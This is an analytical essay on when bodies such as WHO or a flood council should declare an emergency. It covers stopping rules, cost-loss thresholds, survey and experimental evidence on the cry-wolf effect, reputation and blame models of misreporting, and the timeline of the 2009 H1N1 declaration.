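Under Shiryaev's rule, the watcher compares declaring an emergency now with waiting another day. Declaring now risks a false alarm, while waiting allows another day of harm if the emergency has already begun but lets the watcher decide again tomorrow with more evidence. The option to decide later is most valuable when the response is expensive and irreversible.

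Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that a large poultry flock carries a dangerous virus. Culling the flock costs £4 million, and leaving an infected flock alone costs £10 million. The 50% chance is higher than the cost-loss ratio of 40%, so the ministry should cull today under the cost-loss rule.

Suppose a reliable test result will arrive tomorrow, and that a day's delay lets an infected flock do £1 million of extra damage. If the ministry waits, it has a 50% chance of paying £5 million and a 50% chance of paying nothing. The expected cost is £2.5 million, so waiting saves £1.5 million compared with culling now, even though the probability of infection is already above the threshold. Economists call this saving an option value. It exists only because the ministry can't undo a cull if the test is negative.

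More generally, if *C* is the cost of the response, *p* the probability of the threat and *d* the extra damage from waiting, then waiting for a reliable answer is better when

*d* < *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

At 50%, the ministry should wait unless the delay would cost more than £4 million. At 90%, the limit is about £440,000, and the ministry should cull today. It should also cull today if the test took a week and the damage mounted by £1 million a day. If the ministry would cull whatever the test showed, the result has no value and waiting only adds to the damage.

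A reversible response weakens the case for waiting. If a quarantine of the farm cost £300,000 a day and stopped the spread completely, the ministry could impose it today and decide on the cull tomorrow. The expected cost would be £2.3 million, less than that of waiting without a quarantine.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. Health workers may be able to trace every contact of ten patients but not of 1,000, so a delay can permanently remove the chance to contain an outbreak. That loss is part of *d* in the formula. Anyone who argues that a body should wait because its response is irreversible also needs to consider what the threat will make irreversible in the meantime.

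### When the readings are wrong or blind

The optimality results assume that the watcher knows how the readings behave both before and after the emergency begins. The assumption about how they behave afterwards is easier to relax. Lorden also studied a rule that estimates the size of the rise from the data as they arrive. When false alarms are very rare, its delay is nearly as short as if the watcher had known the size from the start. At more ordinary false-alarm rates, not knowing the size makes the delay longer, and the watcher may have to keep and reanalyse all the past readings.

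An error about normal conditions does more damage. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it reasonable to treat the normal pattern as known when changes are rare or the watcher has had time to study it, which may not be true of a new kind of hazard. If the city's laboratory switched to a more sensitive method and normal readings rose by half a standard deviation, the scores on normal days would average zero instead of −0.5, and the total would no longer tend to fall. False alarms would come about every 33 days instead of every 600. By the same arithmetic, if the laboratory kept its old method and a real outbreak raised the readings by only half as much as the city expected, the alarm would take about 33 days.

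Simple CUSUM also treats each reading as independent evidence. If one contaminated batch of chemicals spoils a week of daily tests, CUSUM adds the same error to the total seven times. Some versions can handle readings that depend on one another, but the user has to know how the readings are related.

No stopping rule helps when the test cannot detect the threat, as when tests missed the Bundibugyo virus in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. *D* is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite delay. In the city's case, such a test would keep producing normal readings during the outbreak, and CUSUM would raise an alarm only by chance, about once in 600 days. Each further day of negative results would seem more reassuring but would contain no information about the outbreak.

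Shiryaev's rule eventually declares an emergency even if the watcher knows that the readings are useless. If an emergency has a 1% chance of starting each day, the probability that one has started passes 99% after about 460 days, and the rule declares then, whether or not one has started. In the poultry example, a ministry that relied on a test that never detects infection would never cull, and its expected cost would be £5 million, which is worse than culling at once. But waiting for a test that never gives a false positive is better than culling at once, as long as the test misses fewer than 60% of infected flocks.

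The practical remedy is a second source of evidence that would not fail in the same way, such as a count of unexplained deaths alongside the laboratory tests. The rule for combining the sources also matters. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe systems in which each sensor runs its own CUSUM and a central body declares only when all of them are above their thresholds at the same time. If every sensor can detect the change, this does about as well as pooling all the data, though in simulations only when false alarms are extremely rare. But if one sensor cannot detect the change, it can block the declaration. A body that declares when any one sensor passes its threshold avoids this problem, but it must set each threshold higher to keep false alarms equally rare, so the working sensors take longer to trigger a declaration.

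## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The cost-loss rule leaves out the possibility that false alarms make people respond less to later alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The evidence for it is mixed, and most of it comes from American tornado warnings, which are frequent and usually false.

### Losing trust and ceasing to respond

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is good sense. Suppose a newcomer to the riverside market has no idea how reliable the council's flood alarms are, and treats every level of reliability as equally likely. A standard result in probability, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives the chance that the next alarm will be true:

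(true alarms so far + 1) / (all alarms so far + 2).

Before any alarm, the newcomer estimates a 50% chance that an alarm will be true. One false alarm lowers that estimate to 33%, and three in a row lower it to 20%. For a trader who has already seen 100 alarms, 25 of them true, one more false alarm lowers the estimate only from 25.5% to 25.2%.

The newcomer should still close the stall, because closing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. It would take 19 false alarms in a row to push the estimate below that. People can therefore lose a lot of trust in a warning system and still be right to obey it. The cry-wolf effect is harmful when people stop responding while responding is still worthwhile.

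In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. Every false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Breznitz's book also covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, protective behaviour under time pressure, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm was false.

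This kind of experiment makes the effect easy to find because the volunteers had little information beyond what the experimenter told them, and a cancelled shock left no trace of danger. Someone under a tornado warning can look at the sky or call a neighbour, and can see afterwards that a storm did pass.

### Deaths and injuries

If false alarms weaken the response, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with a regression on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other measured factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

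They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had cut deaths by 4% to 11%. False alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally. This suggested that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, as it appears to have done in 2012.

These figures deserve weight because they count real casualties, but they don't show what anyone did when the warning came. Simmons and Sutter infer a weaker response from the deaths, and some other feature of the places with high ratios could produce the same pattern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, note that most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. The region also has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which add to the worry about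 false alarms. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for the frequency and strength of tornadoes and for lead time, among other things, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody measured. Following the same places as their ratios rose and fell would be a better test, because housing and terrain change slowly.

### What people say they did

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households within a month of one of 17 storms or warnings and asked what the household had done. They compared the answers with the county's false alarm ratio over about three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. For example, if half of households act in one county, about 45% would act in a county with a ratio ten points higher. The same difference in ratio was associated with about 39% lower odds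 of sheltering compared with doing nothing.

Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms affect behaviour, and they urged caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties.

Oddly, nearly two-thirds of the same people rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People's ratings also did not predict how they responded. Perhaps people get used to sirens without noticing how many are false alarms, or perhaps local broadcasters pass on warnings less forcefully where most are false. The regression also did not adjust for the strength of each storm, so people in counties with high ratios may have had less reason to act.

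Lim and colleagues looked for the same effect in the Southeast and did not find it. In the summer of 2016, they ran four online surveys in 12 states, with a total of 4,162 respondents. The false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, but respondents estimated it at 39%. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past alert.

The standard errors are small enough to show a real disagreement with the telephone survey. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, which could have left too little variation in the ratios to show an effect, but the estimates are still precise enough for this comparison. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published results.

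| | Change in the odds of acting when the county's ratio is ten points higher |
|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 6% to 29% lower |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | 3% lower to 15% higher |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | 6% lower to 13% higher |

The first range does not overlap the second and barely meets the third. Memory may explain part of the difference, because the telephone survey asked about a warning within the past month, while the online surveys asked people to recall an earlier tornado, which may have been long ago. The online surveys also covered a single region and deliberately included many mobile-home residents.

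Results for the perceived false alarm ratio also conflict. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) surveyed a large regional sample and matched the answers to the Weather Service's records. People who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the agency less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Their perceptions partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes they had experienced. This is the cry-wolf effect Breznitz would have expected, but the study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a real warning comes.

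In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, by contrast, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted. The same was true of people who thought the alerts were more accurate. Forecasters would consider these beliefs near opposites, but they were almost unrelated among the respondents, so many people evidently did not mean by "false alarm" what forecasters mean. It is also possible that people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often.

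Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster in doubt should issue the warning. Their data do not fully support this. Most of the counties had very high false alarm ratios, so the surveys cannot show how people would behave if most warnings were true. The surveys do show that disbelief in the alert was not the main reason people gave for not acting. 1,341 respondents said they had not thought the storm was a threat, while 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate.

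The same respondents reported feeling relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Tornado warnings have an average lead time of about 15 minutes, and that search could take up much of that time. False alarms may therefore delay people's response without preventing it, and a survey that measures only whether people acted would miss the delay.

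### Close calls and broken sirens

The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force, even if one touches down a mile outside. *False alarms and close calls*, the paper that confused the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate, argued that forecasters should get some credit for such cases. On that view, the official ratio overstates how often forecasters warn without cause.

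The public seems to make a similar distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them suspected lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said false alarms don't exist. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same warning was a false alarm.

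In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports a survey of coastal residents that Dow and Susan Cutter carried out within two weeks of Fran. About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. If those percentages all describe the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while only about 3% did the reverse. The false alarm for Bertha could therefore explain why at most that 3% stayed for Fran, though it may also have discouraged others who left anyway because Fran was stronger.

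Bertha's false alarm may have made some people less willing to leave, but Fran was a stronger storm and may have persuaded them to go anyway. The survey also covers only one repetition. Even so, when Dow asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would not leave, and most of them had stayed for both storms. Only a few mentioned earlier false alarms, while more said their homes were safe.

Only 6% to 8% of respondents named the governor's office as the most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Dow described this as a significant loss of credibility for officials, but the survey had no measurement from before Bertha, so it cannot show that the false alarms caused the loss.

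Nautilus reports that the dam-failure siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State, sounded falsely eight times in four years, starting in July 2020, when a crew working on the system set it off by accident. The first alarm filled the roads with people trying to escape. The mayor now drives to the evacuation site whenever the siren sounds, but nobody follows. One resident who expected to die during the first alarm says she would now wait and check. But the director of the local senior centre says the alarms have left the centre better prepared.

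The Carnation account is one journalist's report on a small town, but it describes what people did and not only what they intended. Warning issuers are commonly advised to explain why an alarm was false. Mackie gives this advice in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for them, because people will then usually keep responding to alarms. Carnation qualifies the advice, since the explanation there was that the equipment and its operators had failed, which gave residents a sound reason to doubt the next siren. An explanation is more likely to help when it shows that the danger was real and the warning reasonable.

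### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

Experiments can vary the false alarm ratio while keeping everything else the same. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes one in which students managed a road maintenance company for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

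A computer advised most of the students when to salt. It used different thresholds for different groups, and half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing each night. The table gives the average expected cost of their decisions.

| Computer advised salting from | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
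|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Among students who were not shown a probability, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the probability while keeping the threshold at 20% saved $59 a night. Seeing the probability also made students follow the advice more often, and it may have raised their trust slightly. Students who saw no probability would have done better to ignore the computer and salt every night, which costs $1,000 a night.

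The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), concludes that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect. At the lowest rate in the table, the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, which probably explains why its advice was no more useful. The experiment doesn't rule out a large gain from a large improvement in accuracy, because even the best group received false advice more than half the time. The students also had only a few dollars at stake and learned each night's outcome straight away.

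Stating a low probability can discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the task, salting the roads was worth the cost once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. LeClerc suggests that such figures seemed too low to justify spending money. Students made the fewest errors when they saw both the probability and a recommendation.

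Probabilities also seem to help with tornado warnings. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* summarises two experiments that compared the standard warning, an outline on a map, with five formats that gave probabilities. People shown probabilities had more trust and better understood how likely a tornado was, though colour-coding the probabilities caused several misunderstandings.

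### When the alarm stays silent

False alarms weaken people's belief that an alarm means danger, and missed alarms weaken their belief that silence means safety. Ripberger and colleagues treat both kinds of error as damaging to trust in the Weather Service, but doubting that silence means safety can make people more cautious.

In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023), described in Nautilus, participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme ones. Participants whose forecasts were prone to false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Spending was higher among those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, whether or not they had received a warning.

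Whether the extra caution is sensible depends on how common the danger is. Suppose the river floods in 20% of weeks and the gauge catches only half the floods, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The chance of a flood in a week without an alarm is about 12%, so traders with a 5% threshold should close anyway. But if floods come in only 1% of weeks, the chance of a flood in a week without an alarm stays below 1% with the same gauge, and traders should stay open. For a rare emergency, then, missed alarms give people little reason to protect themselves all the time. They may still make people trust the certifier less when it does declare an emergency, which would add to the harm of the miss.

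### From local warnings to declarations for governments

WHO declarations are much rarer than tornado warnings, so governments have more to learn from each one. Suppose a government has seen six declarations and considers three of them true. Under Laplace's rule, a false seventh declaration would lower its estimate of the chance that the next one is true from 50% to 44%. That drop is more than 20 times the drop for the trader who had seen 100 flood alarms. Small effects among people who receive frequent warnings are therefore weak evidence that a rare false declaration does little damage.

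But governments depend less on the declaration. A health ministry has its own epidemiologists and can examine the outbreak reports, much as residents of South Carolina checked the Weather Channel. If its experts agree that the danger was real, they may treat an outbreak that fades as a close call. Unlike a household in a tornado's path, a minister may also want to avoid spending money on a distant outbreak, and can cite an earlier false alarm as a reason even if it didn't change what the minister believes.

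Lim and colleagues' reassuring result may not apply to governments either. A household usually spends only a few minutes in a shelter because of a false tornado warning, while a government that has bought vaccines has to defend the spending for years. Coastal evacuation is closer in cost to buying vaccines. Dow found little sign of a cry-wolf effect there, but the evacuation studied followed only one earlier false alarm.

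Even with better statistics, it would be hard to tell whether false alarms make governments less likely to respond to WHO declarations. Tornado researchers can compare counties with different false alarm ratios, but every government receives the same WHO declarations. If responses change from one declaration to the next, the cause could be the disease, the cost of acting or the politics at the time. Governments may also disagree about which declarations were false, since a successful response can make a real emergency look like a false alarm.

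The experiments suggest that WHO could publish a probability with each declaration, so that governments could apply their own cost-loss ratios. For a rare catastrophe, though, the probability might be only 5% or 10%, which could be high enough to justify acting but low enough for ministers to dismiss. The road-salting results support giving a recommendation alongside the number, but participants in those experiments did not have to persuade a parliament to fund their decisions.

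## How fear for its reputation changes what a declaring body says

If people respond less after a false alarm or a missed emergency, a certifier has to think about the next emergency as well as the present one. This gives it an honest reason to move its threshold for declaring an emergency, but may also give it a reason to misstate what it knows.

### Adding credibility to the cost-loss rule

Let *K* be the future loss that results when a false alarm damages the council's credibility, and *M* the future loss that results when a missed flood does. If the council declares, the town pays *C*, and also *K* if no flood comes, so the expected cost is *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*. If the council stays silent, the expected cost is *p*(*L* + *M*). Declaring is cheaper when

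*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K* + *M*).

The council could estimate *K* from how traders behave. Its original gauge and threshold saved about £61,000 per 100 weeks, assuming everyone obeyed. If one false alarm led 8% of traders to ignore every alarm for the next 100 weeks, *K* would be about £5,000. With this *K* and *M* at zero, the threshold is 9.5%, as before. It falls to 6.5% if *M* is £50,000, back to 5% at £95,000, and to 3.3% at £200,000.

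Comparing the new threshold with *C*/*L* shows that credibility raises the threshold only when

*K*/*M* > *C*/(*L* − *C*).

For the market, the right-hand side is 5/95, or one-nineteenth. Concern for credibility therefore gives the council a reason to declare more readily only if a missed flood would damage its credibility more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. If acting instead costs 80% of the loss it prevents, this concern raises the threshold for declaring only when a false alarm does more than four times as much damage to credibility as a miss.

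A council that cared only about its credibility would declare when *p* exceeded *K*/(*K* + *M*). The new threshold always lies between that figure and *C*/*L*. If the two errors are equally damaging to credibility, *K*/(*K* + *M*) is 50%, so concern for credibility raises a threshold below 50% and lowers one above it. The effect is small when the potential losses from the emergency are much larger than the credibility at stake. If a flood threatened £10 million of stock and closing cost £500,000, a *K* of £5,000 and an *M* of £50,000 would barely move the threshold from 5%.

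### When people ignore some of the warnings

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, treat a loss of credibility as a fall in the compliance rate, the share of people who act when warned. They estimate that Aesop's villagers stood to lose $600 of sheep and spent $60 of labour on each rescue, a cost-loss ratio of 10%. The villagers should therefore have tolerated a false alarm ratio of up to 90%, but they stopped coming at about 67%.

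The simplest version of the model assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and that protection costs almost nothing. It also sets the compliance rate equal to the warning threshold, so that people comply more when a smaller share of warnings are false alarms. With a threshold *t*, warnings prevent a share *t*(1 − *t*²) of all losses, where *t* is the compliance rate and 1 − *t*² is the share of losses that occur while a warning is in force. A threshold of 10% prevents about 10% of losses because few people comply, and a threshold of 90% prevents 17% because forecasters seldom warn. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. If everyone complied, the best threshold would be close to zero.

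The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it, but a more flexible version of their model weakens that defence. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, frequent confident forecasts and people who are only mildly put off by false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%. Raising the threshold from 1% to 30% lifts compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts total costs by more than half. But when confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate very few false alarms, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give. Roulston and Smith think the Met Office's threshold implies conditions like these, and many emergency declarations are probably made under them too.

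Part of the model's result also follows from its assumption that only false alarms reduce compliance. This makes *M* zero, so credibility can never be a reason to warn sooner. Roulston and Smith call the link between false alarms and compliance poorly understood, and later surveys and experiments have not settled it. Roulston and Smith would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities, so that forecasters would not have to guess how many false alarms people will accept.

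*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested that advice on students who played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game. In one version, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The chance of a loss averaged 50%, so without a forecast it was best to take the risk. When the chance rose above 75%, students paid 62% of the time if they saw only a recommendation to pay, 88% if they saw only the probability, and 82% if they saw both. Wrong forecasts made students less likely to follow later calls to abandon their usual choice, and the effect was larger when they saw only a recommendation.

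This suggests that a certifier could reduce *K* by publishing its probability, without raising its threshold. But the students saw a call to pay only when the danger was above 75%, so the result may not hold for low probabilities.

### When misreporting pays

A council that openly raises its threshold is still being honest, because traders who know the rule can work out what an alarm means. A body that reports more or less danger than its evidence supports is misleading people. For example, the International Health Regulations define a PHEIC in terms of the risk from a disease, so a Director-General who held back a declaration to protect WHO's standing would be judging something other than that risk.

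In *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (2020), Saed Alizamir, Francis de Véricourt and Shouqiang Wang modelled this problem with WHO in mind. In the model, an agency privately receives early information about each of a series of possible disasters, then sends a message to a stakeholder, who must decide whether to act. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is. De Véricourt writes in *Warning against a pandemic* that member states revise their view of WHO's credibility by comparing its warnings with the outbreaks that follow. These states may also want to do less than WHO would like, because each looks after its own population and economy.

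The model is a game of Bayesian persuasion. In such games, the sender commits in advance to a rule for turning its information into messages, and the receiver knows the rule and allows for it. An agency that exaggerates therefore doesn't fool anyone on average. The best rule depends on its reputation:

| Reputation | What the agency does | What changes as reputation improves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Downplays the threat | It downplays more |
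| Moderate | Reports everything it knows | Nothing |
| High | Sometimes exaggerates the threat | It exaggerates less |

A much simpler example gives one possible explanation, though the full model's reasoning may differ. Suppose a dangerous outbreak comes in 20% of years. The agency either has perfect information or is guessing, in which case its information points to an outbreak in a random 20% of years. Nobody, including the agency, knows which. Its reputation *r* is the probability that its information is perfect. Governments respond to a warning only if the chance of an outbreak is at least 50%. An honest agency's warnings come true with probability 20% + 80% × *r*, so governments respond only if its reputation is at least 37.5%.

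A single false alarm proves that an honest agency with a high reputation was guessing, and its reputation falls to zero. A false alarm proves less if governments know that the agency sometimes warns without evidence. To keep its reputation at 37.5% after a false alarm, the agency must sometimes warn in years when its information points to no outbreak, and the table shows how often.

| Reputation before the false alarm | Share of "no outbreak" years in which it must warn anyway | Share of all its warnings that come true |
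|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% | 87% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 74% |
| 70% | 6.5% | 62% |
| 60% | 11.8% | 49% |

This protection leads to some needless responses. As in the full model, the agency exaggerates more as its reputation gets worse. At 60%, it would have to exaggerate so much that governments would ignore its warnings, so it does better to be honest and accept the risk.

When an agency's reputation is below 37.5%, governments ignore its warnings, so holding one back does no harm that year. An honest agency with a reputation of 35% recovers to 40% if it stays silent and no outbreak comes. Suppressing warnings gives it more of these quiet years, but each one then raises its reputation by less. At 35%, it could suppress almost half its warnings and still get back to 37.5% after one quiet year, but at 33% it could suppress only about a tenth. This matches the full model's odd result that an agency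 with a poor reputation downplays more as its reputation improves.

Some of this misreporting may benefit the public, because it keeps governments willing to respond to later disasters. De Véricourt therefore asks critics to consider such explanations before accusing WHO of misbehaviour. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic he wrote that it was too soon to tell whether the model explained the apparent delay in declaring a PHEIC, since WHO might have misread scarce and ambiguous information. He saw some evidence for the incentives in the model, but thought only careful statistical studies could confirm or refute the model.

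Other pressures could have produced the same delay. In *COVID-19*, a March 2020 interview, Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang pointed to WHO's reliance on China for information and funding, and to China's economic ties with Ethiopia, the Director-General's home country. They did not show that any of these had affected the decision. A government may also distort its messages for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* finds that a government that puts the economy far ahead of health has an incentive to downplay an epidemic, while one with the reverse priorities has an incentive to exaggerate it.

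The model is also easy to fit to events afterwards. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating H1N1 in 2009 and downplaying Ebola in 2014, which would fit the model if WHO's reputation was high before the first decision and low before the second. But it would be circular to infer WHO's reputation from the errors and then use it to explain them. A fair test needs a separate measure of how much governments trusted WHO before each decision. Evidence from 2014 is also needed to determine whether the criticism over H1N1 slowed the Ebola declaration.

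Other assumptions can reverse the result for bodies with high reputations. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert decides whether to endorse a risky action. The model assumes that as the expert's reputation rises, the harm from a failure grows relative to the benefit from a success, so a well-regarded expert demands stronger evidence before endorsing the action. If declaring an emergency is the risky action, a certifier with an excellent record would declare too late, whereas the agency in *Warning Against Recurring Risks* would sometimes declare without cause. We therefore can't predict which error a trusted body will make from its reputation alone.

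Reputation can also affect timing. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) study an analyst who knows how competent he is and chooses when to predict a future event. Any prediction hurts his reputation at first, and a later one hurts it more, but his reputation slowly improves while he stays silent. He therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even though an earlier prediction would be more credible. Unlike the analyst, a health agency has public duties and can't wait for a topic it feels confident about, but it may be similarly tempted to keep quiet.

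### When the threat reacts to the warning

In these models, the agency's reputation depends on whether its warnings come true. This is a poor test when a warning can prevent the event. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, model a terrorist who may put off an attack when the public is alert. A warning that worked then looks like a false alarm, and people respond less to the next one. This can lead to long periods of continuous warning, or to more attacks while the warning level is low, even if the government is competent and has no political motive. Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments decide on warnings and security deployments separately. A government could then put more police on the streets without issuing a public alert that might damage its credibility.

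An adversary who waits can also make the warning body more honest. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who receives unreliable signals about whether an attack is possible and cannot commit to a reporting rule. The adversary can undermine the expert by delaying the attack, which makes warnings look false. The expert is then less tempted to exaggerate, because exaggerating would produce too many false alarms. Both the expert and the people being warned can end up better off than if the adversary did not act strategically.

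Only part of this carries over to epidemics, because a virus won't wait for people to stop listening.

### Credibility and blame

*K* and *M* measure harm to the public, who suffer in later emergencies if nobody believes the certifier. The officials who decide also have a private interest in avoiding blame. An official who cared only about blame would declare when *p* exceeded

blame for a false alarm / (blame for a false alarm + blame for a miss).

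Blame can produce too many declarations as well as too few. If critics punished false alarms and misses equally, the official would wait until a flood was more likely than not, even though the market's threshold is 5%. If they punished only misses, the official would declare at the slightest sign of danger.

Avoiding blame and keeping warnings credible require the same choices when the errors that draw blame also make people less likely to respond, but often they are different errors. After a well-explained false alarm, traders might be as willing as ever to close their stalls, but the council's flood officer might still miss a promotion. An official who is about to retire may escape the damage to credibility, which falls on a successor. A missed emergency that few people notice brings little blame, however much harm it does.

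*A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) shows how blame can stop an official from acting even when the official knows that a threat is severe. The public judges the response only after seeing the outcome, and it learns nothing from the official's choice. Suppose a heavy response costs £3 million, a light one costs nothing, and a bad outcome costs £10 million. If the threat is severe, the heavy response prevents the bad outcome 90% of the time and the light one 30%. If the threat is mild, nothing bad happens either way. The heavy response is worthwhile if the chance of a severe threat is at least 50%. The public initially puts that chance at 52%, so it supports the heavy response.

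If the heavy response succeeds, the good outcome makes the threat look milder. The public's estimate falls to 49%, and people decide that the money was wasted. The official wins approval for the heavy response only if it fails, 10% of the time. The light response wins approval if luck prevents the bad outcome, 30% of the time. An official who wants approval therefore chooses the light response, even though its expected cost is £7 million, compared with £4 million for the heavy one.

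Li and Zhou offer some anecdotal support from American influenza policy. Critics ridiculed President Ford in 1976 for a large campaign against a new strain that proved less deadly than expected, while Presidents Wilson and Eisenhower escaped blame for poor responses to the pandemics of 1918 and 1957. In their model, an official can escape the dilemma if another country faces the same threat later, responds lightly and fares badly, because the public can then see what the heavy response prevented.

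Some experiments have tried to isolate the fear of blame. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. In one, 397 Americans imagined being biological risk experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions, and that a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn society averaged 4.56 if the warning would carry their name and 5.25 if it would be anonymous.

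The researchers told both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so doubts about its effect cannot easily explain the gap. Part of the gap may still reflect concern for the public value of credibility, since a named expert who proves wrong may find it harder to persuade people next time. The participants were also only imagining the choice, so their careers were not at stake. But they reported more fear of blame when the warning would carry their name. Across the studies, people were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so or when the risk was speculative.

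The fear seems well founded, since Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified when the danger did not arrive. Anonymity would help an expert who advises a certifier, but a Director-General cannot declare an emergency anonymously. Stating the probability of the danger may help both the expert and the Director-General. People blamed mistaken warners less, and trusted them more, if they had said how unlikely the danger was.

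## The 2009 H1N1 declaration and the charge of false alarm

WHO declared its first PHEIC in April 2009, over a new influenza virus called H1N1, and declared a pandemic about seven weeks later. Most people who caught the virus recovered within a week without treatment. By early 2010, European politicians were accusing WHO of a false alarm that had wasted large sums of public money. The accusation fits some of WHO's decisions much better than others.

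### From the first cases to the end of the emergency

The fullest account is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), which reports the findings of a Review Committee of experts that WHO convened in 2010. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the committee.

The first cases appeared in Mexico in February and early March 2009, and health officials took them for the end of the usual influenza season. By 6 April they had counted 444 cases of respiratory illness in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. On 12 April Mexico told WHO's regional office that the outbreak might be a PHEIC. On 23 April laboratories in Canada and the United States found that Mexican patients had the same new virus as two children in California.

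| Date | What WHO knew | What WHO did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | The virus was passing between people in two countries. Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, mostly unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. | Declared a PHEIC but kept its pandemic alert at phase 3 |
| 27 April | Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom had confirmed cases. | Moved to phase 4 and said that containment was no longer feasible |
| 29 April | Nine countries had 148 confirmed cases, and an infant had died in Texas. | Moved to phase 5 |
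| 11 June | By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. | Moved to phase 6, a pandemic, and called its severity "moderate" |
| 10 August 2010 | Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and the virus was starting to behave like seasonal influenza. | Ended the pandemic phase and the PHEIC |

WHO declared the PHEIC two days after the laboratories matched the virus, a very short decision delay. The delay was 13 days if counted from Mexico's message of 12 April, but nobody knew on 12 April what was making people ill.

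### What the phases measured

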